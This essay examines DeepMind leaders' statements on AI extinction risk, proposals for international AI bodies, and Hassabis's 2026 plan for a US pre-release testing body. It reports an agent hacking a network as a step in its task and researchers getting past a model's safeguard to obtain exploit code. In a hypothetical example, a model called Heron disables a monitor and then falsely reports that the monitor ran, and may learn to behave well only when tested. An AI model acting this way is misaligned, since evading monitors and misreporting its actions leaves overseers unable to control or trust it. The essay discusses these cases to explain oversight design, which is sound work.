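p(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Fridman asked Hassabis for his, and described the event as human civilisation destroying itself. Hassabis said he didn't have a number, because a number "would imply a level of precision that is not there". He called the whole notion a little ridiculous. The risk was "definitely non-zero", he went on, and "probably non-negligible", which he found sobering enough.

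He took the same position with Allen in December. According to TeamDay, he called the risk "non-zero" and dismissed precise percentages as "nonsense because no one knows". He added that if the risk is not zero, "you must put significant resources and attention on that". He seems to have been describing the chance that an advanced system gets past its guardrails, which would not necessarily end civilisation, because the system could soon be brought back under control.

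Ibrahim, by then the company's chief AI readiness officer, spoke to Fortune in August 2026 for *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (Royle, 2026). Royle asked her about human extinction, the subject of the statement she had signed in 2023. "It's not zero," Ibrahim replied, adding that anything beyond that would be "just me guessing". She thought it would be irresponsible for the company not to discuss existential risk. She also thought businesses had not talked enough about what could go wrong with the internet and social media when deciding what to invest in, and that the pandemic had shown that people do not always see a catastrophe coming.

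Legg's 2011 estimate of the chance of extinction, "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", assumes that human-level AI already exists, so it doesn't account for the chance that it is never built.

Pichai, who runs Google, came closer than Hassabis to giving a figure. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), Pichai told Fridman that he was optimistic about p(doom) scenarios but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". He may have meant that the risk would be high if people did nothing, and that he expected them to act.

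Leaders elsewhere have been more willing to give percentages. The table includes the best known, and the event matters as much as the figure.

| Date | Who | Probability | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Legg | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction soon after human-level AI | An interview that year |
| 2025 | Pichai | "Actually pretty high" | The "underlying risk" in p(doom) scenarios | Axios |
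| July 2025 | Hassabis | "Definitely non-zero", "probably non-negligible" | Human civilisation destroying itself | Lex Fridman Podcast |
| September 2025 | Amodei | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | Axios |
| By September 2025 | Musk | Up to 20% | p(doom), with no definition reported | Axios |
| December 2025 | Hassabis | "Non-zero" | p(doom), in the summary's wording | TeamDay |
| August 2026 | Ibrahim | "Not zero" | Human extinction | Royle |
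| By August 2026 | Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction within three decades | Royle |

Amodei's 25% and Hinton's 10–20% may be compatible, because Hinton's figure is for extinction and Amodei's is for things going really badly, which includes extinction and other outcomes such as a permanent dictatorship. Amodei could put extinction at 2% and the other disasters at 23%. Hinton also gave a deadline and Amodei, as reported, did not. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described "doom" as a catch-all for several routes to catastrophe, from people with AI-designed biological weapons to systems beyond human control, so two people who both answer "20%" could be worried about different things.

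### What "non-zero" leaves open

A made-up example shows how little the word "non-zero" tells anyone. Legg's forecast for most of the past fifteen years was a 50% chance of what he now calls minimal AGI by 2028. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe that follows from it, one multiplies that 50% by the chance of catastrophe if minimal AGI does arrive by then:

P(AGI by 2028 and catastrophe) = P(AGI by 2028) × P(catastrophe, given AGI by 2028)

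The figures in the left-hand column below are illustrations. Neither Legg nor anyone else at the company has proposed them.

| Hypothetical chance of catastrophe, given minimal AGI by 2028 | Multiplied by 50% | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1 in 200 |
| 10% | 5% | 1 in 20 |

All three results are non-zero, so Hassabis and Ibrahim could believe any of them, but the highest is a hundred times the lowest. If the risk were 1 in 2,000, a government that expected AI to cure major diseases might reasonably settle for safety tests and reporting rules, but at 1 in 20 it would be hard to defend leaving the decision to private companies at all.

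"Non-negligible", the other word Hassabis used with Fridman, rules out a somewhat wider range of probabilities, but people disagree widely about which risks are small enough to neglect. Few passengers would board an aeroplane with a 1 in 2,000 chance of crashing, while some investors would happily accept the same chance of losing all their money.

In November 2026 Legg raised his forecast to 65%, which would raise the three results to 0.065%, 0.65% and 6.5%. Each is less than a third higher than before, while moving from one row of the table to the next multiplies the result by ten. The results therefore depend much less on the AGI forecasts, which the leaders discuss freely, than on the conditional chance of catastrophe, which they decline to discuss. Using Legg's 2011 range as the conditional chance would give 2.5% to 25% with the 50% forecast. However, he gave those two estimates many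 years apart, and he may have changed his mind about the danger since 2011.

A full estimate of p(doom) would be higher than any of these products, because they leave out catastrophes that would follow if AGI arrived later and those that people could cause with systems weaker than AGI.

### Should they give a number?

The best argument for Hassabis's refusal to give a precise probability comes from his own researchers. Shah and colleagues want developers to write a safety case for each system, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. For a model with dangerous capabilities, some of that evidence would come from testers who try to get past its safeguards. The researchers write that such tests can measure how hard it is to reach the dangerous capability, but that relating the result to overall risk needs more research. If the testers can't turn their results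 into a probability, Hassabis could hardly have produced a precise one from the same evidence.

Hassabis said nobody knew, among other things, what the technology would be able to do, how quickly it would take off or how easy it would be to control. At Stanford he added that a lot depended on what people did in the next few years. Unlike a weather forecast, a p(doom) estimate could affect the outcome it predicts, because a government that hears a high one might act to reduce the risk.

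These are good reasons not to give a precise figure such as "7.3%", but weaker reasons not to give a range. Legg gave one in 2011, "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", which was too wide to imply false precision. Hassabis has for years given ranges for when AGI will arrive, though that is also very uncertain. He also tells audiences that AI will have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, and multiplies the two to get a hundred. Nobody could measure that, but he evidently finds a rough figure useful for conveying the scale of the change. Ibrahim has been more consistent. In the same interview, she also wouldn't endorse Musk's prediction that money won't matter by 2036, because she doesn't think anyone can predict the future state of the world.

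AGI is easier to forecast than extinction in one respect, because researchers can extend the trend of yearly improvements in AI systems but have no series of past extinctions to extrapolate from. Even so, Hassabis needs some idea of the size of the risk to support his own conclusion. He told Allen that a non-zero risk demands significant resources, but that does not follow. The chance that a large asteroid will hit the Earth next year is also non-zero, and nobody thinks a tenth of the world's astronomers should work on it full-time. He told Fridman that research to define and address the risks of AI probably needed ten times more effort than it was getting. That makes sense if he thinks the chance of catastrophe is well above trivial, as he presumably does, and it would help the public to know how high he thinks it is.

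Nate Soares, who had compared AI to a bridge that engineers disagreed about, and his colleague Aaron Scher object to a similar vagueness in the phrase "experts disagree". They think it conceals the range of the experts' estimates, from about 5% to about 90%, because most people take it to mean that some experts see a danger and others don't. If the disagreement is really between 5% and 90%, both sides think the danger is intolerable by the standards of any other industry, and a government could act before they settle it.

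Soares and Scher are right about the phrase, but the bottom of their range is too high, because some prominent researchers put the risk close to zero. A fair description of the disagreement has to include those researchers, but that doesn't justify ignoring the higher estimates. Giving equal weight to the three hypothetical chances above, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, produces an average of 3.7%, which is 37 times the lowest estimate and about a third of the highest. Equal weights are arbitrary, but the high estimate accounts for most of the average unless its weight is very small. Hassabis's "huge uncertainty" is therefore a reason to take the risk seriously, and it could in principle be included in a rough estimate.

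He says he won't give a number because it would be falsely precise. He also has practical reasons not to give one, though he doesn't cite them. Journalists would quote the number without its range or definition, as they do with Amodei's 25%, and if it were high, people would ask why he was building the technology.

### LeCun's case for a very low number

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when its leaders did not sign the 2023 statement, thinks talk of human extinction is wildly exaggerated. He would dispute both figures in the multiplication. He does not believe that large language models, the technology behind Gemini and its rivals, will lead to human-level intelligence by themselves. In his view, they learn mainly from text and lack the understanding of the physical world, the lasting memory and the ability to plan that even animals have. If he is right, Legg's estimate of a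 50% chance by 2028 is much too high.

LeCun also thinks human-level AI would be unlikely to turn on people. He argues that humans want to dominate one another because they evolved as a social species with hierarchies, and he sees no reason why intelligence alone should give a machine the same desire. Engineers would choose its objectives and build in guardrails. They would also improve it step by step, as they did with jet engines, which became extremely reliable without anyone first proving in theory that they could be safe.

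Part of LeCun's view is close to Google DeepMind's official position. Hassabis said in December 2025 that AGI would probably need one or two more breakthroughs on top of scaling up existing systems. Shah and colleagues also count on improving their defences as systems gradually become more capable. They disagree with LeCun about whether developers can safely learn from failures as they go. They want precautions against severe harm before there is clear evidence of it, because nobody would be left after an extinction to investigate and fix the cause, as an airline can after a crash.

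The hacks of 2026 count somewhat against LeCun's argument about motives. An agent can break into another company's network without wanting power, if it treats the break-in as a useful step in its assigned task. But the damage was limited and companies could respond to it, which is roughly how he expects engineers to learn. His argument does much less to answer the fear of misuse, because plenty of people already want to hurt others and a perfectly obedient machine could help them.

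## What would a CERN, an IAEA or an IPCC for AI do?

Hassabis thinks that no country can deal with misuse or loss of control alone, because an AI system built in one place can affect people everywhere. Since 2023 he has compared the international bodies he wants to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the physics laboratory CERN, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and sometimes the United Nations. These bodies do very different jobs. The IPCC writes reports, while the IAEA sends inspectors into nuclear plants, so a company could help an AI body write reports and still oppose inspections.

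### The proposal of October 2023

In a Guardian interview before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Hassabis said the world had to act immediately (Milmo, 2023, *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*). He wanted to begin with "something like the IPCC" and build from there. Eventually he would like "an equivalent of a Cern for AI safety", and then perhaps, "one day", an equivalent of the IAEA "which actually audits these things", according to OODA Loop's *AI risk must be treated as seriously as climate crisis*.

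The IPCC reviews published research on climate change and does none of its own. Governments nominate scientists, who write down what the research establishes and how confident they are. Government delegates then go through the summary with the scientists and approve it line by line. This is slow, but a government that has approved a sentence can't easily dismiss it as alarmism. An IPCC for AI would have no power over any company, but it might assess whether current models could help an amateur make a biological weapon, or how often they deceive the people testing them.

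CERN, near Geneva, runs particle accelerators that are too expensive for most countries to build alone. Its member states share the cost, and physicists from universities around the world use the machines. Hassabis described to the Guardian a version for AI in which researchers from many countries would work together on making AI safe.

The IAEA checks whether countries that promised not to build nuclear weapons are keeping that promise. Each country declares its nuclear material. Inspectors measure it, seal containers, install cameras and compare what they find with the country's accounts. If the figures don't match and the country can't explain why, the agency can report the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. An IAEA for AI would audit declared AI projects and, if it copied the original closely, also look for undeclared ones.

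Suleyman and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had suggested starting with an IPCC-style body shortly before Hassabis did, as IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* noted. His sequence makes sense, since governments might accept inspections more readily once they had agreed on the danger and researchers had worked out what inspectors should look for.

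The problem is that such a sequence takes a long time. The IAEA was founded in 1957, 12 years after the bombing of Hiroshima, and the treaty behind most of its inspections, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, came into force in 1970. The IPCC was founded in 1988, 27 years before the Paris Agreement on climate change. Hassabis told the Guardian that "we can't afford the same delay with AI", and by the latest of his forecasts, AGI would arrive in 2028 or 2029, only five or six years after that interview.

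Governments did take something like his first step. At Bletchley they commissioned a review of the science of AI risk, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, and the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025. The experts who write it have the final say over the text. Governments don't approve it line by line as they do an IPCC summary, which is awkward for them to disown for that reason. Governments have built nothing comparable to his CERN or IAEA for AI.

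### How the plan changed

Hassabis described a more ambitious CERN on his company's podcast. According to a listener's notes, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind the podcast*, he still thought a "CERN for AI" was the best path for the final few years of the AGI project. He uses the same name for two proposals that would affect Google very differently. A CERN for AI safety could study systems that companies went on building and selling. But if the final years of the AGI project moved to a joint laboratory, the companies would presumably have to stop doing that part themselves.

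By 2025 he was more doubtful that countries would cooperate. At the AI summit in Paris that February, he told Axios (2025) that rules to control AI only work when most nations agree to them, and that agreement was getting harder. "It seems to be very difficult for the world to do," he said, citing climate as an example.

In April, Perrigo asked him what kept him up at night. He named international standards and cooperation among countries, companies and researchers as the field approached the final steps to AGI. He wanted the standards to cover how developers build systems, what goals they give them and how people use them. In the same interview, he said he did not expect collective action on climate change to come quickly enough to matter. He was counting on new technology instead, including AI, which he compared to the cavalry.

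This makes the IPCC an odd model for Hassabis to have chosen. It has done its job well, yet by his own account governments still haven't acted fast enough, which suggests that agreement on the science is not sufficient. In climate policy, he can at least hope that technology from outside the field will help solve the problem. For AI risk, that technology would have to be AI itself. Shah and colleagues do hope to use AI to supervise AI, though only if the supervising system is trustworthy.

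In some of his talks that year he added a body like the United Nations. The CERN would do the research, the IAEA would watch for unsafe projects, and the UN-like body would let many countries decide together how to use AGI. The other comparisons leave out who makes that decision, which matters because even a perfectly safe AGI would make somebody very powerful. But in the UN General Assembly, every country has one vote and most resolutions are not binding, while Security Council decisions can bind every member and five countries can veto them. Giving the United States and China a veto over how AGI is used would have very different results from giving every country an equal vote.

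Hassabis was more pessimistic by 2 June 2025, when he spoke at the South by Southwest festival in London. "The most important thing is it's got to be some form of international cooperation," he said, because the technology crosses all borders, but this looked "quite difficult in today's geopolitical context". The Star's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation ‘difficult’* reported that 58 countries, including China, had recently called in Paris for closer coordination on governing AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign, and Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative sector". Hassabis asked for "smart, adaptable regulation" that could follow the technology wherever it went. This was much less specific than his 2023 request, and few governments would object to it.

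At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis still described an international CERN equivalent for AI as an ideal way to take the final steps to AGI, but he did not expect governments to build one and said international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment". He put his practical efforts into other proposals. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* reported that he and Amodei had called for a US-led coalition at the G7, the group of large rich democracies. In July he proposed a US standards body, which he hoped would be "a strong starting point for creating shared international standards", according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*.

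Hassabis was still likening his proposed body to the IAEA in conversations with peers, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：DeepMind CEO卸任前推动成立AI安全机构，已与美财长等讨论* (2026), which summarised a Wall Street Journal report. Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI's top table* (2026) specified that he meant the role it might eventually play internationally. In July he publicly compared it to the self-regulator of American stockbrokers. It was Altman who publicly proposed an IAEA for AI that month, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). His US-led forum would certify countries and companies, and those that complied would get access to frontier models and markets.

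Hassabis still argues, much as he did in 2023, that AI crosses borders, and he still ultimately wants international standards and some kind of inspector. But in 2026 he would start with tests in one country, rather than with the scientific agreement among many countries that he would have sought first in 2023.

He has a fair case for the change, because the United States could set up a body much faster than the world could agree on one, and most of the leading companies are American. But ITPro doubted that China would follow an American standard and reported that China wanted a global body open to all countries. An inspectorate that began as an American institution might have particular trouble getting into Chinese data centres.

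### The institutions his researchers described

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published three months before the Guardian interview, covered many of the same ideas in much more detail. Three of its 11 authors, Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and Allan Dafoe, worked at Google DeepMind. The others included Miles Brundage of OpenAI and Bengio. The authors thanked Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, for discussion and input, so he had probably read a draft, though that doesn't mean he agreed with it.

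The paper first sets out the jobs that might need doing internationally, from safety research to monitoring compliance, and then identifies four kinds of institution that could do them.

| Institution | Main job | Existing bodies it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what experts agree on about AI's risks and benefits | IPCC |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check that they do | IAEA; the International Civil Aviation Organization |
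| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and share access to it | Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries; the IAEA's reserve of nuclear fuel |
| AI Safety Project | Do safety research on a large scale | CERN; the fusion project ITER |

The commission's main problem is a shortage of science to summarise. A recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers, and the body of research on the risks of advanced AI was far smaller. The experts could also come under political pressure. If governments nominated them, as they do for the IPCC, they would have no mature discipline to help them resist it. Wide membership would make the commission more legitimate but would also make agreement harder to reach. Ho and colleagues conceded that smaller, less official advisory panels might keep up with the technology better.

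Companies could make the shortage worse by publishing less. Climate scientists publish almost everything they know, so the IPCC can read it. Hassabis had suggested in TIME that AI companies might soon have to stop publishing openly. If they did, an IPCC for AI that worked only from published papers would miss much of the evidence about the most capable systems.

The governance organization could check compliance in several ways. The least intrusive would be for countries to report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement. A stricter option would be to check that each country had adopted the right rules and was enforcing them, as international bodies already do for aviation and shipping. The most intrusive would be to have inspectors look for large data centres and go inside. It would be harder to get countries to agree to more intrusive checks.

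Ho and colleagues suggested an incentive already used in aviation. Countries can refuse flights from places that lack certification under international safety rules, and they could likewise refuse AI products from countries that had not met an AI standard. This might work well on a country that wants to export AI, but it would do less to restrain a government building a system for its own army. The researchers also acknowledged that states might be especially reluctant to join a high-stakes agreement for fear that others would cheat in secret.

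They also worried that international standards, which usually take a long time to write, would lag behind the technology. They noted that a model considered "frontier" a year earlier could already be outdated and widely available. An organization regulating frontier models would have to keep revising its scope, or it would soon be supervising ordinary office software.

The collaborative has the most speculative purpose. Sharing advanced AI could give countries a reason to accept limits on their own AI development, much as a guaranteed supply of reactor fuel gives a country less reason to enrich uranium. It might also reduce their fear of falling behind. But the systems most worth sharing may also be the most dangerous to spread, and Ho and colleagues thought the collaborative might have to exclude states likely to use them for non-peaceful purposes. They also doubted that access alone would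 do much for poor countries that lack the education and infrastructure to use it.

The safety project is the one Hassabis described to the Guardian. It would recruit leading researchers and give them a lot of computing power, but it would depend on AI companies for models to study. The companies would worry that somebody might copy a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Researchers could avoid this problem when testing a model's behaviour by using it remotely, as customers do. They would need the weights to study its inner workings, though an older and less sensitive model may be good enough. Ho and colleagues also feared that the project would draw safety specialists away from the companies, where new systems are built. Joint appointments at the project and a company might help with this.

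None of the four matches the CERN that Hassabis described on the podcast. His version would combine the collaborative's power to build frontier systems with the safety project's research, and Ho and colleagues allowed for such combinations. But it would also face the difficulties of both, which would be hard to manage with only a few years to get started.

### Could inspectors count computing power?

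IAEA inspectors can look for specific materials, an advantage that AI inspectors would lack. Every nuclear weapon requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are rare, hard to produce and detectable by their radiation. The agency treats about eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, so it knows roughly how much missing material should alarm it.

Computing power is the closest thing AI has to plutonium. Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, housed in large data centres, and only a few countries dominate the supply chain for them. Ho and colleagues thought this might make major projects easier to track. They cited earlier proposals that also took inspection seriously, including one by Altman and two of his OpenAI co-founders and another by Anka Reuel and Gary Marcus, who rarely agrees with Altman about AI.

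They also cited *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), in which the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit worked out how inspectors might check compliance with rules on large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were working on. The developer would keep records of how it had trained the model, and inspectors would test whether those records could really have produced the snapshots. Somebody would also have to track the chips after manufacture, or a developer could train a forbidden model on undeclared ones. The scheme resembles nuclear accounting, since in both cases inspectors check a declaration against physical evidence.

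Unlike plutonium, however, a given amount of computing power buys more every year. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Suppose that a dangerous model costs $100 million to train today and that inspectors watch every training run above $50 million. At that rate, the cost of an equally dangerous model after *t* years is

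cost = $100 million × 10^(−*t*/2)

The model's cost falls below the $50 million threshold after about seven months, to $10 million after two years and to $1 million after four. These estimates draw partly on image recognition, and other systems may improve faster or slower, but inspectors would have to keep lowering the threshold and checking more projects. Nuclear inspectors don't have this problem, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays at eight kilograms.

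Unlike plutonium, a model's weights can also be copied. An inspector can notice that plutonium is missing, but a thief who copies weights leaves the original in place and does not need to train anything. Counting training runs would therefore do little about stolen models, or about models whose developers publish the weights.

Inspectors could also learn less from chips than from plutonium about what someone is making. The same data centre can train a model to forecast the weather or to break into computer networks, so inspectors would need to test the finished models too. But as Shah and colleagues conceded, nobody yet knows how to turn the results of such tests into an estimate of overall risk.

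Even perfect measurements would not make a country stop. The IAEA relies on a treaty that most countries have joined, and on the Security Council for enforcement. This does not always work. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty and tested a bomb three years later. AI has no such treaty and no agreed punishment for breaking one. The nuclear treaty also allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons, and they accept inspections only at sites they choose. Those five, which include the United States and China, are also the Security Council's permanent members. An IAEA for AI would need to inspect the United States and China above all, and either could veto Security Council sanctions against itself.

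Ho and colleagues thought that adequate monitoring across major political divides would be highly difficult but not hopeless, since the major powers might share an interest in safety. Automated monitoring might let inspectors check a training run without learning the secrets behind it. They also noted that negotiations over verification were fraught for the chemical weapons treaty and failed for the biological weapons treaty, though both treaties exist. The biological case may be the closer parallel to AI, because the equipment is ordinary, the material copies itself and much of the work has innocent uses.

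The comparison with the IAEA therefore works best for the largest training runs over the next few years, while they still need huge data centres. Hassabis put an IAEA equivalent last in his sequence, to arrive "one day", but if training keeps getting cheaper, an inspectorate that monitors chips would be most useful early on.

### Would a joint project be safer than a race?

CERN has no commercial rivals, so its physicists can share data with colleagues in other countries without hurting a business. Its founding convention also rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results public. AGI would have obvious commercial and military value, and publishing how to build it would create the risk from bad actors that worries Hassabis.

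Google's history shows how hard the ban on military work would be to keep. When Hassabis joined Google, he obtained a pledge that it would never use DeepMind's AI for military or weapons purposes. Perrigo reported in April 2025 that the pledge was gone, and that Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the militaries of the United States and Israel, among others. Hassabis denied having compromised. He said the world had become much more dangerous and democratic values might not win out. Governments in a joint AGI project could make the same argument, and some of them would be worried about each other.

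A closer precedent than CERN may be the Atomic Development Authority, which the United States proposed in 1946 and which Ho and colleagues mention in passing. It would have controlled the most dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, so that no country would need to race for a bomb. The United States would have given up its own bombs only once the system was working, and the Soviet Union, which had none yet, rejected that order. A proposal from whoever leads in AI would meet similar suspicion, especially if the leader kept its best model while the others signed.

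"CERN for AI" can mean anything from an unusually well-funded research programme to a worldwide monopoly. *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear* described the most thorough version, a Multilateral AGI Consortium (MAGIC) that would be the only facility in the world legally allowed to do high-risk research and development on advanced AI. Its supporters want to take AGI out of private hands altogether. Chatham House, the London foreign affairs institute, described a softer idea that was spreading among academics and policymakers, an international research coalition inspired by CERN's scale and collaborative spirit. Such a coalition could exist alongside Google and OpenAI.

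Exclusivity would let a joint project slow down. If Google and its competitors kept building AGI outside the project, its managers would face the same pressure as any company, and they would also have to persuade dozens of governments before each decision. With no rivals, they could spend two extra years on a safety problem and lose only time. This is a strong argument for exclusivity for somebody who thinks that loss of control is the greatest danger and that the race is its main cause.

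Pooling resources could also bring AGI closer. CERN's members pool their money to do experiments that none of them could afford alone, and a joint AI laboratory might do something similar. If five companies each had a fifth of the chips, the laboratory could use all of them for a single training run five times larger than any one company could manage, and the best researchers would no longer duplicate one another's work. The managers could use this advantage for safety, but the governments funding the laboratory might want cures and economic growth soon.

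A monopoly would also concentrate power. Competing companies limit one another, and a customer or government that distrusts one can turn to another. Whoever controlled the only AGI project could control the most valuable technology in the world, and a spy would have just one set of weights to steal. Ho and colleagues, however, thought a neutral coalition with its own advanced AI might moderate the power of rival states. That supports adding a project to the existing ones much more than it supports replacing them.

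This is probably why Hassabis sometimes adds a body like the UN. If there is only one AGI, it matters a great deal who decides what to do with it, and a laboratory's scientists have no particular right to make that decision. But governments would have to agree on the body before the laboratory succeeded, because afterwards those who controlled the laboratory would have little reason to share control.

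### What Google would have to give up

An IPCC for AI would require very little from Google, which could lend some researchers and share unpublished safety findings, including embarrassing ones. A CERN for AI safety would require more, such as the weights of at least some Gemini models and the time of people like Rohin Shah, whom Google DeepMind needs for its own work.

An IAEA for AI would inspect the company's data centres. Google would have to declare large training runs, keep records that outsiders could check and accept that an inspector's findings might stop a project. It would also have to trust the inspectors, who might come from countries that want its technology. The Cyprus Mail wrote that the challenge for even his more modest proposal would be to persuade rival laboratories to disclose technology they guard closely.

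Under a CERN for AGI, Google would lose control of the advanced AI research it bought DeepMind for. The joint laboratory would need the company's leading researchers and a large share of its chips. If the laboratory had exclusive rights to develop the most advanced models, Google would have to stop developing its own. It might still sell weaker models, or products based on whatever the laboratory licensed. A UN-like body could then decide who might use AGI and for what, including whether any army could use it, and Google would have to accept those decisions.

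Neither Hassabis nor any other leader of the company seems to have said that Google would accept terms like these. The most specific offer, in the July 2026 proposal, is that developers would initially submit their most capable models to outside testers up to 30 days before release. That would be a real concession, but Google would still own and sell Gemini. When the Wall Street Journal asked about Hassabis's plans in August, a Google spokesperson said that making advanced models safe was vital to society and that he was uniquely placed to advance that goal, according to 凤凰网. The reported reply did not mention giving up chips, weights or control over AGI.

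Hassabis could not have made such an offer alone even when he was chief executive, because Google owns the models and the data centres. He has not run Gemini since 5 August 2026. Pichai would have to make any offer to put it into a joint project, and Kavukcuoglu would have to carry it out. Alphabet's shareholders would want to know what they were getting in return.

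## How would the standards body Hassabis proposed in July 2026 work?

On 14 July 2026, Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States set up a body to test the most capable AI models before release. Developers would take part voluntarily at first, but later a model would have to pass the tests before anyone could deploy it in the US. The plan was far more specific than the AI versions of CERN and the IAEA that he had talked about since 2023.

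### The six weeks before the essay

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Officials had earlier considered 90 days, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*. Participation was voluntary, and the order expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing. The director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, would decide which models the order covered, and officials would develop classified tests of models' hacking ability to inform that decision.

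Later that month, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick took the much more drastic step of putting both models under export controls, a legal tool designed for physical goods. TechCentral reported that Amazon researchers had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, the researchers simply asked the model to read some software and fix its flaws, and it found vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic argued that weaker rival models could do the same, but it had to switch off its two models worldwide overnight.

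Anthropic then negotiated for two and a half weeks to get its models back, with no established rules for either side to follow, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. OpenAI, hoping to avoid a similar crackdown, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis told Axios that the crackdown on Anthropic was "a bit of a wake-up call".

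Hassabis spent months briefing the Trump administration, the heads of other laboratories and European officials before he published his plan. On 17 June, probably while Anthropic's models were still offline, he and Altman attended a working lunch with Trump and other leaders at the G7 summit in Évian, France. TechCentral reported that the July proposal built on what AI executives had pitched there.

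The 30-day period was therefore already US policy. Hassabis wanted a specialist body to run the tests and to look for biological and other dangers as well as hacking. He also wanted the tests, which were voluntary under the June order, to become compulsory.

### What FINRA does

Hassabis modeled his proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for American brokerages, licenses the people who sell securities, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, and resolves disputes. Its members fund it through fees, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026).

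FINRA is powerful because federal law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to belong to it, so a firm that it expels loses most of its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. The government gets a large expert regulator without paying for it, and the industry benefits from rules written by people who know the business.

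Testing frontier models would be expensive, which is probably why this arrangement appealed to Hassabis. The testers would need a lot of computing power, and the body would have to compete for staff with companies that pay AI researchers extremely well. Hassabis wrote that most of the money would likely have to come from industry.

### Who would run it, and what would it test?

In the essay, Hassabis wrote only that the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, which would allow independent members to be a minority. In an interview with Axios, he described a board with an independent majority, including Turing Award winners, alongside people from industry, government and open source.

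The body would choose benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, and set a threshold on them. Any model above the threshold would count as "Frontier-class", whatever country it came from and whether or not its developer published the weights. Models below it, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

A threshold based on ability avoids one problem with counting computing power, because a dangerous model scores highly even if training it took little computing power. But Hassabis also wanted the body to update the benchmarks as AI improved. If it raised the threshold every year to keep up with the best models, a model that could help somebody make a pathogen might count as frontier in 2026 and be exempt in 2028, even though the pathogen would be just as deadly. The body could avoid this by keeping a fixed threshold for each dangerous ability, but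 Hassabis did not discuss this.

The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and other high-risk areas, and the body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories where national security was involved. Testers would check AI agents for deception and attempts to bypass safety guardrails. They would also check whether a developer watermarked AI-generated images and whether its model reasoned in text people could read. If people can't read a model's reasoning, the model could plan something harmful without its overseers noticing.

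Hassabis suggested revising the tests about every three months initially and dropping those that had become too easy. At first, the body would develop the tests in consultation with the companies. Eventually it would write its own and keep them unpublished, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them without making it safer. The body would also encourage the companies to publish model cards, vet key staff, protect their systems from intruders and fund safety research.

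### One model's way through the process

Suppose an invented company called Northgate finishes a model called Heron and plans to release it on 1 October. Heron scores above the threshold, so it is Frontier-class and Northgate becomes a "Frontier Lab". Hassabis told Axios that this label would carry prestige, which he hoped would encourage companies to take part.

"Up to 30 days" sets a maximum, so Northgate can hand over Heron on 1 September or wait until 24 September and leave the testers a week. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) described the period as "at least 30 days", which would be a much stricter rule than the one Hassabis proposed.

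The testers ask Heron to break into a copy of a water company's network, and it fails. Biologists at a National Laboratory find that it gives little useful help with a pathogen. Then the testers give it a long office task on a computer where a monitoring program slows it down. In four of 100 attempts, Heron switches the monitor off and reports afterwards that the monitor was running the whole time. The testers conclude that Heron failed the deception test.

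During the voluntary phase, Northgate could release Heron on 1 October anyway, since Hassabis proposed no penalty. But the company would probably hesitate, because federal officials might well know the result, and Lutnick had shown in June that they could act against a model they disliked.

During the compulsory phase, Northgate could not deploy Heron in the US until it passed. The company would presumably retrain and resubmit it. Retraining might teach Heron to leave monitors alone in general, or only to recognise this test and behave well during it. The unpublished tests would help the body tell which had happened, if it had enough of them.

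Hassabis did not specify whether four failures in 100 would be too many, how long a second review could take, or whether Northgate could appeal. His rule would apply only to the US market, so Northgate might be able to sell Heron in Europe in the meantime. Its engineers could also keep using Heron to help build the next model.

If Heron eventually passed and a customer then found a way to make it write malware, Northgate would have to work with the body on a fix. This would be practical if Heron ran on Northgate's own computers, but if Northgate had published the model's weights, it could not repair the copies others had downloaded.

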